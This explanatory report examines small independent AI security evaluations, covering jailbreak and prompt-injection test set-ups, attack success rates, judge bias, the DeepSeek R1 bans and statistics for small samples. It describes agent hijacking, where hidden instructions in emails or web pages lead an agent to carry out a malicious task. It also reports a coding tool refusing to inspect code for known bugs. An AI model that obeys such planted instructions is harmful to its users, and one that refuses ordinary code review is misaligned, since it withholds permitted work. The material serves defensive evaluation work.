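# How practitioners weigh small independent AI security evaluations

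## What a small independent AI security evaluation is

A small independent AI security evaluation is a test of AI models, run by someone other than their developer, that uses only a few prompts, scenarios or runs. The models are mostly large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and software agents that read email or write code. Security firms, consultants and lone researchers run these tests and usually publish the results on a company blog or a personal site, without peer review. The sample may be a few dozen requests or three pieces of flawed code. One of the best-known tests, Cisco's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, used fifty prompts.

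A standardized evaluation, by contrast, follows a documented protocol that a laboratory, government institute or benchmark body can repeat on the next model. "Independent" means only that the tester did not build the model. The tester may still sell a product that competes with or depends on it.

### Resisting attack and doing security work

Some of these tests measure how well a model resists attack. One kind of attack is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developer wants it to refuse. Another is a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. Security researchers also call this agent hijacking when the model is working as an agent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post by the US government's Center for AI Standards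 and Innovation (CAISI), describes the usual set-up. An agent gets a legitimate task in a simulated workplace or bank, and while working on it reads data that contains a second, malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

Testers mostly report such results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests or attempts on which the attack worked, but there are other measures. For example, FAR.AI, a research organization, tested four leading models under identical conditions to find what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

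Other tests measure how well a model finds security flaws in existing software or writes new code without them. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the company Echo had three models scan the same three open-source projects. The models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 distinct potential issues remained, only one of which all three models had found. *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on a code-writing test in October in which Claude and GPT-6 topped the leader board.

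A refusal counts as a success in a test of resistance to misuse but as a failure in a test of how well a tool finds bugs, so a buyer who mixes up the two can get the answer backwards. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the personal blog "I've done some things", gave a range of models source files containing nine known bugs, all originally found by Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release. Google's Antigravity coding tool refused to look in eight of the nine cases. A misuse test might credit those refusals, but they made the tool useless to someone who wants code checked, and the post dropped it from the rankings.

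### How a tester gets from prompts to a percentage

Suppose a consultant has 40 prompts and a couple of days to advise a client which of two models, A and B, better resists jailbreaks. This hypothetical study follows the usual steps, and at each one the consultant makes a choice that can change the result.

The consultant starts by choosing the models and their settings. Every model runs in a harness, the surrounding software, tools and settings, which may add instructions, filters or extra reasoning time. If the consultant reaches model A through its programming interface and model B through a consumer app with an additional filter, the study compares two products, and the result may have little to do with the models inside them. Such mismatches easily arise for practical reasons. In the nine-bug test, *I've done some things* ran the Claude models inside Anthropic's own coding agent, because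 that was cheaper on a subscription, and ran the others in a plain harness. Earlier trials had suggested that a full agent did not help any model, so the mismatch may not have affected the results, but a reader who saw only the results table would not know about it.

The consultant next draws 40 prompts from a public list of several hundred harmful requests. Which prompts are drawn determines both how hard the test is and what it measures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reexamined 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier jailbreak study and found that many were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, was borderline in seven and was plainly allowed in two. Answering harmless prompts is proper behavior,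 but it still raises a model's ASR.

The consultant then sends each request as it stands, puts all 40 through a known jailbreak, or develops a new attack for each model. The consultant also sets an attack budget, which is the number of attempts, or the money or time, that the attacker may spend on each request. CAISI measured the effects of both choices on agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. An attack that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. On a separate set of five malicious tasks, allowing 25 attempts with the same attack instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 25 is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%.

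A judge then decides which answers count as successes. The judge may be a person, a simple rule (such as checking whether the reply contains a refusal phrase) or another AI model. Our consultant uses a model and finds 10 clear successes against A and 14 against B. Another seven replies from A and two from B open with a warning and then give part of what the prompt asked for, and the consultant must decide whether to count them.

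A fairly accurate judge can still bias a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally vulnerable, with a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The expected measured rates are nevertheless 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, because the judge's errors are mostly missed successes on the first and mostly failures counted as successes on the second.

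The consultant then divides successes by trials, and even this step involves a choice. If four of B's replies never arrived because the connection timed out, the consultant can count them as failed attacks or leave them out of the total.

| How the consultant counts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear successes only, all 40 prompts | 10/40 = 25% | 14/40 = 35% |
| Partial answers count as successes | 17/40 = 42.5% | 16/40 = 40% |
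| Clear successes only, missing replies left out | 10/40 = 25% | 14/36 = 39% |

On the same answers, A looks ten points safer in the first row and slightly less safe in the second. The missing replies matter less here, but they can matter a great deal. In the nine-bug test, GPT 5.5 Pro topped the chart with a 50% detection rate, but it had used up its $100 budget after four cases and found two of the bugs. *I've done some things* explains this beside the chart and says the whole exercise "is not proof of anything."

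Last, the consultant publishes a table and decides what to include with it (model versions, dates, prompts, full transcripts) and what advice to give. The advice doesn't have to follow the scores. Kilo, which makes AI coding tools, had an AI judge grade how well models found three planted vulnerabilities. The judge preferred GPT-5, but Kilo's *We Tested 6 AI Models on 3 Advanced Security Exploits* recommended o3.

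### Why so much of the evidence is grey literature

Librarians call documents of this sort grey literature. The most common definition, which NUSL's *Grey literature definition* quotes on a Czech library site, dates from a 1997 conference in Luxembourg. It covers whatever government, universities, business and industry produce in print or electronic form, including reports, theses, conference papers and trade literature, so long as it is "not controlled by commercial publishers". *Towards a Prague Definition of Grey Literature* proposed a narrower definition, which also requires that intellectual property rights protect the document and that it be good enough for a library or repository to collect. A security firm's blog post fits the Luxembourg definition because publishing is not the firm's main business, but it fits the Prague definition only if someone thinks it worth keeping. In AI security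 the term usually covers blog posts, company reports and white papers. It describes how a document reached the public, not how careful the study was.

Small independent evaluations are common partly because they take few resources. A tester needs an account with a model provider and some prompts, but no laboratory and often no colleagues. The nine-bug test took one person several hours of running time over a few days. Some of the models in these studies cost very little to run.

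The other reason is speed. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, a post for the security firm AISLE, tested whether small, cheap models could spot some of the same bugs. By April 9, Fort had published the post and amended it in response to a critic's retest. By April 17, Semgrep, a second firm, had results on two of the same bugs, reported in *Needles and haystacks* (2026).

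Journals are much slower. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluate language models, many of them medical. In journal articles from 2026, the newest model tested was typically 569 days old when the article appeared. For preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review, it was typically 228 days old. Among that year's publications in all formats for which a successor to the tested model could be identified, 97% came out after the successor's release.

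Gabashvili's figures put most of the delay before peer review. Among journal articles with usable records, the newest model tested was already a median of 299 days old when the manuscript reached the journal, and the journal then took a median of 137 more days. Choosing a model, running the study and writing it up seem to take longer than review, so a blog post gains some of its speed by skipping review and probably more by being a small piece of work. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, also found that the typical academic paper tested models well short of the best available at the time of testing, and that only 18.4% of the papers they read in full gave the date of the test. An organization that must decide this month whether to allow a model released last week often has only grey evidence available.

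### Three claims from one table

The consultant's first count was 10 of 40 against A and 14 of 40 against B. A client could draw any of three conclusions from it.

An existence claim is that an attack can work at least once, for example that someone has jailbroken model A. One success is enough to prove it, provided a competent person has read the answer and confirmed that it gives the forbidden help. If the test used 40 prompts, the other 39 could be badly chosen without weakening the claim.

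A rate claim is about how often attacks of a stated kind succeed, here that a quarter of them succeed against A. This claim also depends on the other prompts, which have to resemble the attacks the client expects. The judge's errors have to be small or known, and there have to be enough prompts that chance does not greatly distort the figure.

A ranking claim is a claim that one model is more secure than another. To support it, an evaluator must meet the requirements of a rate claim for both models, test them under equal conditions, and find a gap too large to be explained by chance. The consultant found a gap of four requests, which disappeared when the partial answers were counted.

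Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar distinction in statistical terms. Saying that the judge marked 10 of 40 attacks as successes describes what happened in the test. A claim about attacks in general is an inference, and a claim that one system is safer than another is an evaluation, which also depends on whether the attack success rate measures what people mean by "safe". They exempt testers who attack a system only to produce an "existence proof" that it can misbehave, since these testers are not trying to measure anything.

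Tests of security work lead to the same three claims, and Fort's post shows that some can be much better supported than others. Fort gave eight models a function from the FreeBSD operating system that contained one of the bugs Mythos had found, and asked each model once to assess it. All eight found the bug. This is solid evidence for the existence claim that cheap models can recognize this flaw once somebody has isolated the right code, and Fort published the transcripts so anyone can check.

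The eight-out-of-eight result is much weaker when read as a rate, because a model that reports a flaw in any code it reads would also have scored 100% on that test. The critic, Chase Brower, gave one of the models the repaired version of the function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tested models three times on each version and listed the results for six of them. All six flagged the flawed code every time. Only one cleared the repaired code every time, and three never cleared it.

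Semgrep varied another condition, the amount of code, by running five models eight times each on the whole file and then on the single function. Given the whole file, Claude Opus 4.6 never named the right FreeBSD function as its main finding, though it did identify the function after reconsidering in seven runs. Given only the function, it identified the flaw and part of its mechanism in all eight. A success rate for finding this bug therefore means little unless the tester reports how much code the model had to search.

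Fort argues that the tests do not yield a ranking of models. Qwen3 32B found the FreeBSD bug but missed a subtler one in OpenBSD, another operating system, and rated that code as sound. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) nevertheless claims in its title that GLM 5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, "beats Claude". The summary limits this claim to models "given nothing but a prompt", so the comparison does not reflect how a company would use Claude inside a coding agent, with tools and access to the whole codebase.

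## How practitioners use these evaluations when choosing a model

Anyone choosing a model is likely to come across claims such as Semgrep's "beats Claude", but it is hard to say how much these affect the choice, because no published study appears to have measured how practitioners weigh small independent security tests. The nearest evidence comes from interviews about public benchmarks (shared sets of test questions with a common scoring method), the checks that product teams run on their own software, and the use of language models in security work. These studies are small and record what people say they do. The bans on DeepSeek in early 2025 give some evidence of what organizations did.

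### Bad scores count for more than good ones

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024: eight in research, eight in product development and three in policy. All used benchmarks to compare models, but outside research few thought a good score was enough to settle a decision. A poor score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it chosen. One research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project.

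This veto pattern probably applies to security tests as well, but the evidence is thin. In the clearest examples, people building a model saw it score lower than an earlier version and looked for the mistake. They knew the earlier version well and could quickly repeat the test. Readers of a security firm's blog post seldom have either advantage. One software developer also disagreed outright, saying he had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark. Hardy and colleagues sorted interview passages by theme, but their counts don't separate approvals from rejections. They tagged 10 passages in which a decision followed directly from a benchmark result, 14 in which the result influenced a decision and 2 in which it had no effect.

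The interviews make it clearer why a high score was not enough. A policy researcher explained that a benchmark shows which of two models is better, but deciding whether to deploy either one depends on how good it is in absolute terms. An engineer gave the example of several models that all score between 70% and 80% on a legal benchmark. Those scores might be excellent if human lawyers score 60%, or far too low if the work requires 99%. Similarly, if the share of attacks model A resisted is ten percentage points higher than model B's, a company still can't tell from that difference whether A is safe enough to read its mail.

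Most of the product and policy staff therefore supplemented public benchmarks, often with tests of their own. One scientist had to measure safety against his company's internal policy, which no public benchmark covered. A chief technology officer found no benchmark for the kind of data his customers cared about, and his company examined the model's output by hand.

### Why teams run their own checks

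Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at this home-made testing in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewing 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Most built products on models that other companies had trained. Twelve described starting with "vibe checks", trying the system informally and judging whether the output seemed right. Some were quite methodical. A designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different fictional characters, read the results aloud and entered marks out of ten in a large spreadsheet. A data scientist used a few manual prompts to work out what to look for, then generated a larger set of answers with different models and settings for users to rate. Some teams used public leaderboards to draw up a shortlist, but none ran a full standard benchmark suite on its product.

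Larger companies work in a similar way. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Teams there spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms, and 46.5% reported choosing their metrics ad hoc.

Seventeen of the 19 practitioners had trouble turning an evaluation into an improvement, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. One team agreed with a tester that its chatbot was patronizing but could not tell whether to change the chatbot's instructions, its persona or the length of its answers. Another participant asked what would happen if a product scored 0.5 for "groundedness", meaning how well its answers rest on the customer's documents. Nobody would say whether the company would withdraw the product, and the participant suspected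 that the team might ignore a score it disliked. A third participant described colleagues who learned of problems late in development and released the product anyway. These accounts are evidence against the veto pattern. A bad score is unlikely to stop a product unless someone with the authority to stop it has decided beforehand what score would be too low.

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks may be a necessary adaptation to how language models behave, whereas earlier researchers mostly saw them as a stopgap until better metrics arrived. Developers train these models for general use, but each team needs them for something specific. The same prompt can produce different answers, and users often disagree about which is right. Familiar metrics yield a number without showing what to fix, and new evaluation tools can take more time to learn than they save. Van der Maden and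 colleagues would rather help teams make their informal checks more systematic than replace them.

The argument is persuasive for qualities such as tone and usefulness, but only part of it applies to security. Whether an agent forwarded a confidential file is usually a question of fact, and a few informal tries will probably miss a rare failure that could do great harm. The argument is also about people who test their own product with their own users in mind, an advantage that a stranger's quick test of the bare model lacks.

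*Security in a Workflow* (2026) shows how small a part a security test can play in choosing a model. It describes a research project in which AI agents find and repair software flaws. Before running the test, the researchers had narrowed the field by favoring open models, partly because security practitioners had told them they were reluctant to send sensitive source code to hosted ones. They then used an 80-question cybersecurity test as a first filter on 25 candidates. The six models in their screening table scored between 95% and 98.8%, a spread of three questions, so the test could hardly rank them. The researchers also recorded whether each model supported "skill integration", a practical feature, and only three of the six did.

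### Whose results buyers trust

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers, six of them graduate students, about public rankings of models. All eight distrusted the rankings but used them as "weak priors", rough starting beliefs that narrow a search. Seven chose models mainly on peers' recommendations, and seven relied heavily on their own trials. One reported trusting peers most, then third-party companies, and the model's developer least. If security buyers think the same way, they will find an independent test more credible than the developer's own figures even before they look at its method. But these researchers were choosing tools for their own projects and had much less at stake than a company that must protect its customers' data.

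*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's systems for attacks. The interviews covered 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. All but one participant distrusted the companies that provide language models, mainly because sensitive data might leak, but 19 reported using commercial cloud models in their security work. Many said they had little choice because of competitive pressure.

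Several practitioners had learned about a model from small trials in their own workplace. One team ran a tool based on a language model on more than 300 emails that had slipped past its spam filters, and the results pleasantly surprised the analyst who described them. Another team tested automated report writing, unsure whether customers would accept the quality, and later put it into regular use. Other results were bad. A manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, and a security tester found that a misconfigured Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, exposed every employee's salary. Each trial gave direct evidence about the system the organization meant to use, though none would support a claim about models in general.

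Public agencies often have less information. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a questionnaire that US state and local governments give to AI vendors, interviewing 19 vendors and officials and reading 39 completed forms. Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, and none of the evaluations that vendors reported used a public dataset. One vendor wrote only that its product had reached 90% accuracy in internal testing. Agencies often relied instead on general certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO standards, which cover a vendor's practices but provide little information about how its model behaves. Some also followed up on vague answers with further questions. An official could likewise follow up on a small independent test by asking the vendor whether the reported weakness affects its product and how it knows.

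Demand for such evidence is growing. In World Economic Forum surveys, the share of organizations that assess the security of their AI tools rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. In 2026, 40% conducted periodic reviews before deployment and the other 24% assessed their tools once. The figures count organizations with any assessment process, which could range from a checklist to a thorough test.

### What lay behind the DeepSeek bans

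The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within weeks security firms had published tests of it and governments had begun to ban it. Judging by the dates and the stated reasons, the bans seem to have been mostly a response to worries about data rather than to the tests.

On January 28, Italy's privacy regulator asked DeepSeek how it handled user data, and on January 30 it ordered a block. Fortune (2025) described Italy's government as the first outside Asia to act against DeepSeek. The same day as the order, Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek’s AI Restricted by ‘Hundreds’ of Companies in Days* (2025) quoted an executive at the security firm Armis, who said that hundreds of the firm's clients had worked to block access. The executive cited possible leaks to the Chinese government and weak privacy safeguards. About 70% of Armis's clients had asked for a block, according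 to The Asia Business Daily's *Hundreds of Companies Block Access to DeepSeek*.

Most of the security research came out that same week. Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* lists three reports. On Wednesday, January 29, the security firm Wiz disclosed that DeepSeek had left a database with chat histories open to anyone who found it. On Thursday, Palo Alto Networks reported that basic jailbreaks worked on R1, and on Friday, Enkrypt AI reported getting harmful content in 45% of its tests. Cisco's fifty-prompt test came out around the same time. The Italian regulator began asking about user data before the three reports Axios lists, and both its order and many of the company blocks came before Enkrypt AI published. Wiz's discovery may have influenced some of these decisions, but it concerned how DeepSeek stored data, not how the model answered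 prompts.

Later decisions could have drawn on the jailbreak results, but press accounts of those decisions do not mention the results. Fortune reported that Taiwan's government cited a security risk, and that NASA and the US Navy acted over security and privacy. "Security" could include jailbreaks. The Conference Board's *State and Federal Governments Move to Ban DeepSeek on Government Devices* (2025) gives national security and privacy as the grounds for the American orders and compares them with the earlier restrictions on TikTok, which also had a Chinese owner. Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say* likewise describes officials' concerns about data privacy and sensitive government information.

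One small independent analysis did help prompt a bill to ban DeepSeek from federal devices, which two members of Congress introduced on February 6. Their press release, Capitol Releases' *Gottheimer, LaHood Introduce New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Americans from DeepSeek* (2025), cited "new research" that DeepSeek's code could share user data with China Mobile, a state-owned company that US regulators had already banned. Fox Business' *House reps unveil bill banning DeepSeek from US government devices* attributes the research to Feroot Security, a Canadian firm, and describes hidden code on the login page of DeepSeek's website. Representative Josh Gottheimer told the Associated Press, in a story that the Manila Bulletin carried, that this was "enough of an alarm" to justify an immediate ban.

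Feroot identified where the chatbot's code could send data. The bill's sponsors did not need to know how often the code sent data, or whether other chatbots were worse, because they considered the capability alone unacceptable. The finding also confirmed a fear that many officials already had. The bill was still pending in late March.

The uses a ban still allows can also reveal the reason for it. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so an organization with enough hardware can run a copy on its own servers. That keeps prompts away from DeepSeek but does not make the model harder to jailbreak. If an organization blocks the chatbot but allows a local copy, its main concern is probably data privacy. Almost all the security staff Thurner and colleagues interviewed thought that running models in-house would easily deal with leaks.

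The public record contains more about bans than about purchases, because governments usually have to explain their bans, while companies don't have to explain what they buy. Small tests may well have helped sell some models without any public record of it.

### When a weak test is reason enough to block a model

A test too weak to justify buying a model can still be reason enough to reject one, because the two possible mistakes are seldom equally harmful. A company can approve a model that turns out to be unsafe for its purpose, or block one that would have been fine.

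Let *p* be the probability that the model is unsafe for the intended use, *L* the loss from approving an unsafe model, and *R* the loss from blocking a safe one. The expected loss is *pL* from approving and (1 − *p*)*R* from blocking, so blocking has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *R*/(*L* + *R*). The table applies this to two uses, with invented losses in arbitrary units.

| Use of the model | Cost of approving an unsafe model (*L*) | Cost of blocking a sound model (*R*) | Block if the chance that it is unsafe exceeds |
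|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that reads and answers customers' email | 100 | 5 | 4.8% |
| Drafting aid for public marketing copy | 2 | 10 | 83% |

Suppose the only evidence is a weak test, which unsafe models fail 60% of the time and safe models 20% of the time. A failure triples the odds that a model is unsafe (0.6/0.2 = 3), and a pass halves them (0.4/0.8 = 0.5).

The company first considers a well-known model for its email agent and puts the chance that it is unsafe at 3%. That is below the 4.8% threshold, so the company would approve the model without a test. If the model fails a test, the chance rises to 8.5%, and the company should block it. The company then considers an unfamiliar model and puts the chance that it is unsafe at 30%. A pass on the same weak test reduces this to 17.6%, still far above the threshold. To get below it, the model would need to pass four such tests in a row,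 and the tests could not share the same errors.

For the drafting aid, however, the company should use even the unfamiliar model if it failed the test, because its chance of being unsafe would be only 56%, well under the 83% threshold. The veto makes sense when a wrong approval would be much worse than a wrong rejection and the test could move the estimate across the threshold.

Security staff reason in much the same way about alerts. Someone can review and dismiss a false alarm, while a missed attack may let an intruder stay in the network. Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed thought language models should lean toward false alarms. One analyst pointed out that an administrator can unlock a mistakenly locked account the next day. But another warned that wrongly cutting off a critical server disrupts the business.

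Blocking a model is easier while a company is still choosing and can reverse its decision than after it has built a product around the model. This may partly explain why some teams in van der Maden and colleagues' study went ahead despite known problems. The people who decide on a release may also bear little of the loss if something goes wrong.

*TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for researchers in public administration, rejects the veto altogether. It recommends running a small test of one's own and warns against using leaderboards either to select or to dismiss a model. This rule suits a researcher, for whom wrongly selecting or dismissing a model would mean some lost time and a weaker study, better than it suits the email agent.

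A company can also respond to a bad result by limiting what the model can do. Suppose the agent drafts replies but an employee sends them, which reduces the loss from an unsafe model from 100 to 10. If the agent's value also falls, from 5 to 3, the threshold for blocking it rises from 4.8% to 23%, so the well-known model that failed the test, at 8.5%, becomes acceptable. Enkrypt AI's chief executive recommended something similar for DeepSeek R1, telling Axios that it might be viable for narrow uses with guardrails and continuous monitoring.

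### The alternative may be no safer

A company that blocks a model usually picks another one, which has flaws of its own that perhaps nobody has looked for. The calculation so far leaves out this new risk. Axios noted that American models could also be jailbroken, although researchers were finding it harder to do.

Suppose the company needs an email agent, and its only alternative to the well-known model is an untested model with a 10% chance of being unsafe. The well-known model failed the test, but its chance of being unsafe is still only 8.5%, so switching would increase the company's risk. The failed test may also mean that the alternative's risk is higher than 10%, since many attacks work on more than one model.

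DeepSeek's sudden popularity prompted a burst of testing, while a less popular model might have gone months without any. A buyer who rejects every model with a bad published result will therefore tend to favor models that have had little testing. Blocking a tool can also drive its users elsewhere. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that employees were already forwarding company data to their private email so that they could paste it into ChatGPT.

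This objection does not rule out a veto, but it gives the company a good reason to run the same test on the alternative before switching. A test of a few dozen prompts is usually cheap to run. In the example, if the alternative passes, its chance of being unsafe falls from 10% to 5.3%, and the company should switch. If it fails, the chance rises to 25%, and the company should keep the model it was about to block.

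## Sample size: what fifty test prompts can show

A few dozen prompts can tell a very weak model from a fairly strong one, but they can seldom rank two similar models. Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1 has examples of both. Cisco, which sells AI security software, published the test on January 31, 2025, and all six models it covered are now obsolete. The arithmetic still matters because tests of this size remain common. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used fifty requests to compare eight jailbreak methods, and they do not claim that the differences they found are statistically significant.

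### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests, and used an automated jailbreaking program to test each model with them. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 0 so that each model would give nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time. Software looked for refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. Cisco put the total cost at less than $50.

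The program found a jailbreak for all 50 prompts against R1, a 100% attack success rate. The rate against OpenAI's o1-preview was 26%. Fortune's *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) reported only these two rates. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* named the other four models and reported rates between 36% and 96% for them.

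Cisco showed the individual figures in a chart, and press reports repeated most of them. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* reports 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Fisher's (2025) *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its "Safety and Security"* reports 86% for GPT-4o, and Techzine reports 96% for Llama 3.1 405B. The 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro is less certain because it comes from CodingMall, which gets Claude's figure wrong. With 50 prompts, each success adds two percentage points, so 26% is 13 successes and 36% is 18.

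### From a count to a range

Suppose a model's true attack success rate is *p*, meaning the attack would work on that share of all requests of this kind. If a tester draws *n* of those requests at random, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly *k* successes is C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* prompts out of *n*. The count varies a good deal between draws. If two models both had a true rate of 31%, for example, their scores on separate sets of 50 prompts would differ by at least five successes, the gap between Claude and o1-preview, about a third of the time.

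A confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates based on the observed rate, *p̂*. Most textbooks calculate it as *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence and the square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed and the true rate. This formula fails when the observed rate is at or near 0 or 1. R1's observed rate is 1, so the term under the root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that fifty prompts leave no uncertainty about the true rate.

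The textbook formula for a 95% interval is also too optimistic in less extreme cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They advise against using the formula with fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, published in 1927.

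The Wilson interval keeps every true rate *p* that would make the observed result unsurprising. It calculates the standard error from *p* itself and not from *p̂*, so a rate stays in the interval if |*p̂* − *p*| ≤ *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), with *z* = 1.96. Solving for *p* gives the two ends:

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

When every attack succeeds, the lower end of the interval simplifies to *n*/(*n* + *z*²). For R1, that is 50/53.84, or 92.9%. The table gives the intervals for all six models.

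| Model | Successes out of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 86% | 74% to 93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32 | 64% | 50% to 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 24% to 50% |
| o1-preview | 13 | 26% | 16% to 40% |

### Which rankings survive

Fifty prompts are enough to support the headline result that R1 was far easier to jailbreak than o1-preview, because their confidence intervals are more than 50 percentage points apart. R1 was also clearly easier to jailbreak than Claude and Gemini under the conditions of this test.

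The claim that R1 was the weakest of the six is much less certain. Only two prompts separate it from Llama, and two equally weak models could easily differ by that much. The data are consistent with o1-preview being anywhere from 8 points worse than Claude to 27 points better.

Two models' intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is unlikely to be chance. The intervals for GPT-4o and Gemini overlap by a couple of points, but two models with the same true rate would differ by this much less than 2% of the time, because both results would have to be far off in opposite directions. An interval or significance test for the difference itself is a better check.

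Six models make 15 pairs, and testing them all at the usual 5% level gives a good chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if the models are equally secure. The Bonferroni correction, a strict remedy, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which leaves a threshold of 0.33% for each pair. Nine of the 15 pairs differ significantly at that threshold. The six that don't are the five pairs of neighbors in the table and the pair of R1 and GPT-4o. The test can therefore support a rough ordering, with R1 and Llama near the top for vulnerability and Claude and o1-preview near the bottom, but not an exact ranking of all six.

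Fisher correctly told customer-service companies that R1 had not done considerably worse than Llama and GPT-4o, and noted that OpenAI had more than a million paying business users despite GPT-4o's 86%. Techzine contrasted R1 with the robust guardrails of chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and wrote that only Llama came close to R1's score, which would have misled GPT-4o users. A company that blocked R1 because of Cisco's numbers and moved to GPT-4o would have had only weak evidence of an improvement.

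### How many prompts a comparison needs

Before running a test, an evaluator can work out its power, the probability that it will detect a difference that really exists. By convention testers aim for 80%. Suppose the true rates are 26% and 36%, and the evaluator uses a different random set of prompts for each model. The number of prompts needed per model is

*n* = (1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

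where *p̄* is the average of the two rates and 0.84 is the multiplier for 80% power. The answer is about 335. With 50 prompts the power is about 19%, so a test of Cisco's size would miss a real ten-point gap roughly four times out of five. Money was probably not the obstacle. At Cisco's rate of less than a dollar a prompt, all 400 HarmBench prompts would have cost less than $400.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) is unusually explicit about this limit. The study used 50 prompts for each combination of model, attack and task, partly because generating and judging answers is expensive. It reports that when success rates are near 50%, a sample of this size can reliably detect only gaps of at least about 28 percentage points, and that the sample was clearly too small to separate GPT-4 from Claude 3, which differed by 2.8 points.

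An evaluator can compare two models more reliably by giving both the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt. Some requests are easy to get past almost any model and others are hard, so with separate samples one model may get more of the easy ones. Shared prompts remove that difference, and only the prompts where the attack works on one model but not the other provide evidence about which is weaker.

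McNemar's test uses this idea by treating each prompt on which the models differ as a coin toss and calculating how likely a split at least that uneven would be if the coin were fair. The gain depends on how often the models succeed and fail together, as the table shows for a model with a true rate of 26%. The last column assumes that on 5% of prompts the attack works only against the model that is stronger overall.

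| True rate of the weaker model | Prompts per model, separate samples | Prompts in all, same prompts for both |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | about 1,280 | about 470 |
| 36% | about 335 | about 155 |
| 46% | about 90 | about 57 |
| 56% | about 41 | about 33 |

If the two models' results were unrelated from prompt to prompt, pairing would not help, and the ten-point comparison would still need about 335 prompts. In practice, models often share weaknesses, so pairing often helps. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that evaluators compute the difference for each question and publish the standard error of those differences along with the scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang that found paired analysis several times more powerful than unpaired analysis.

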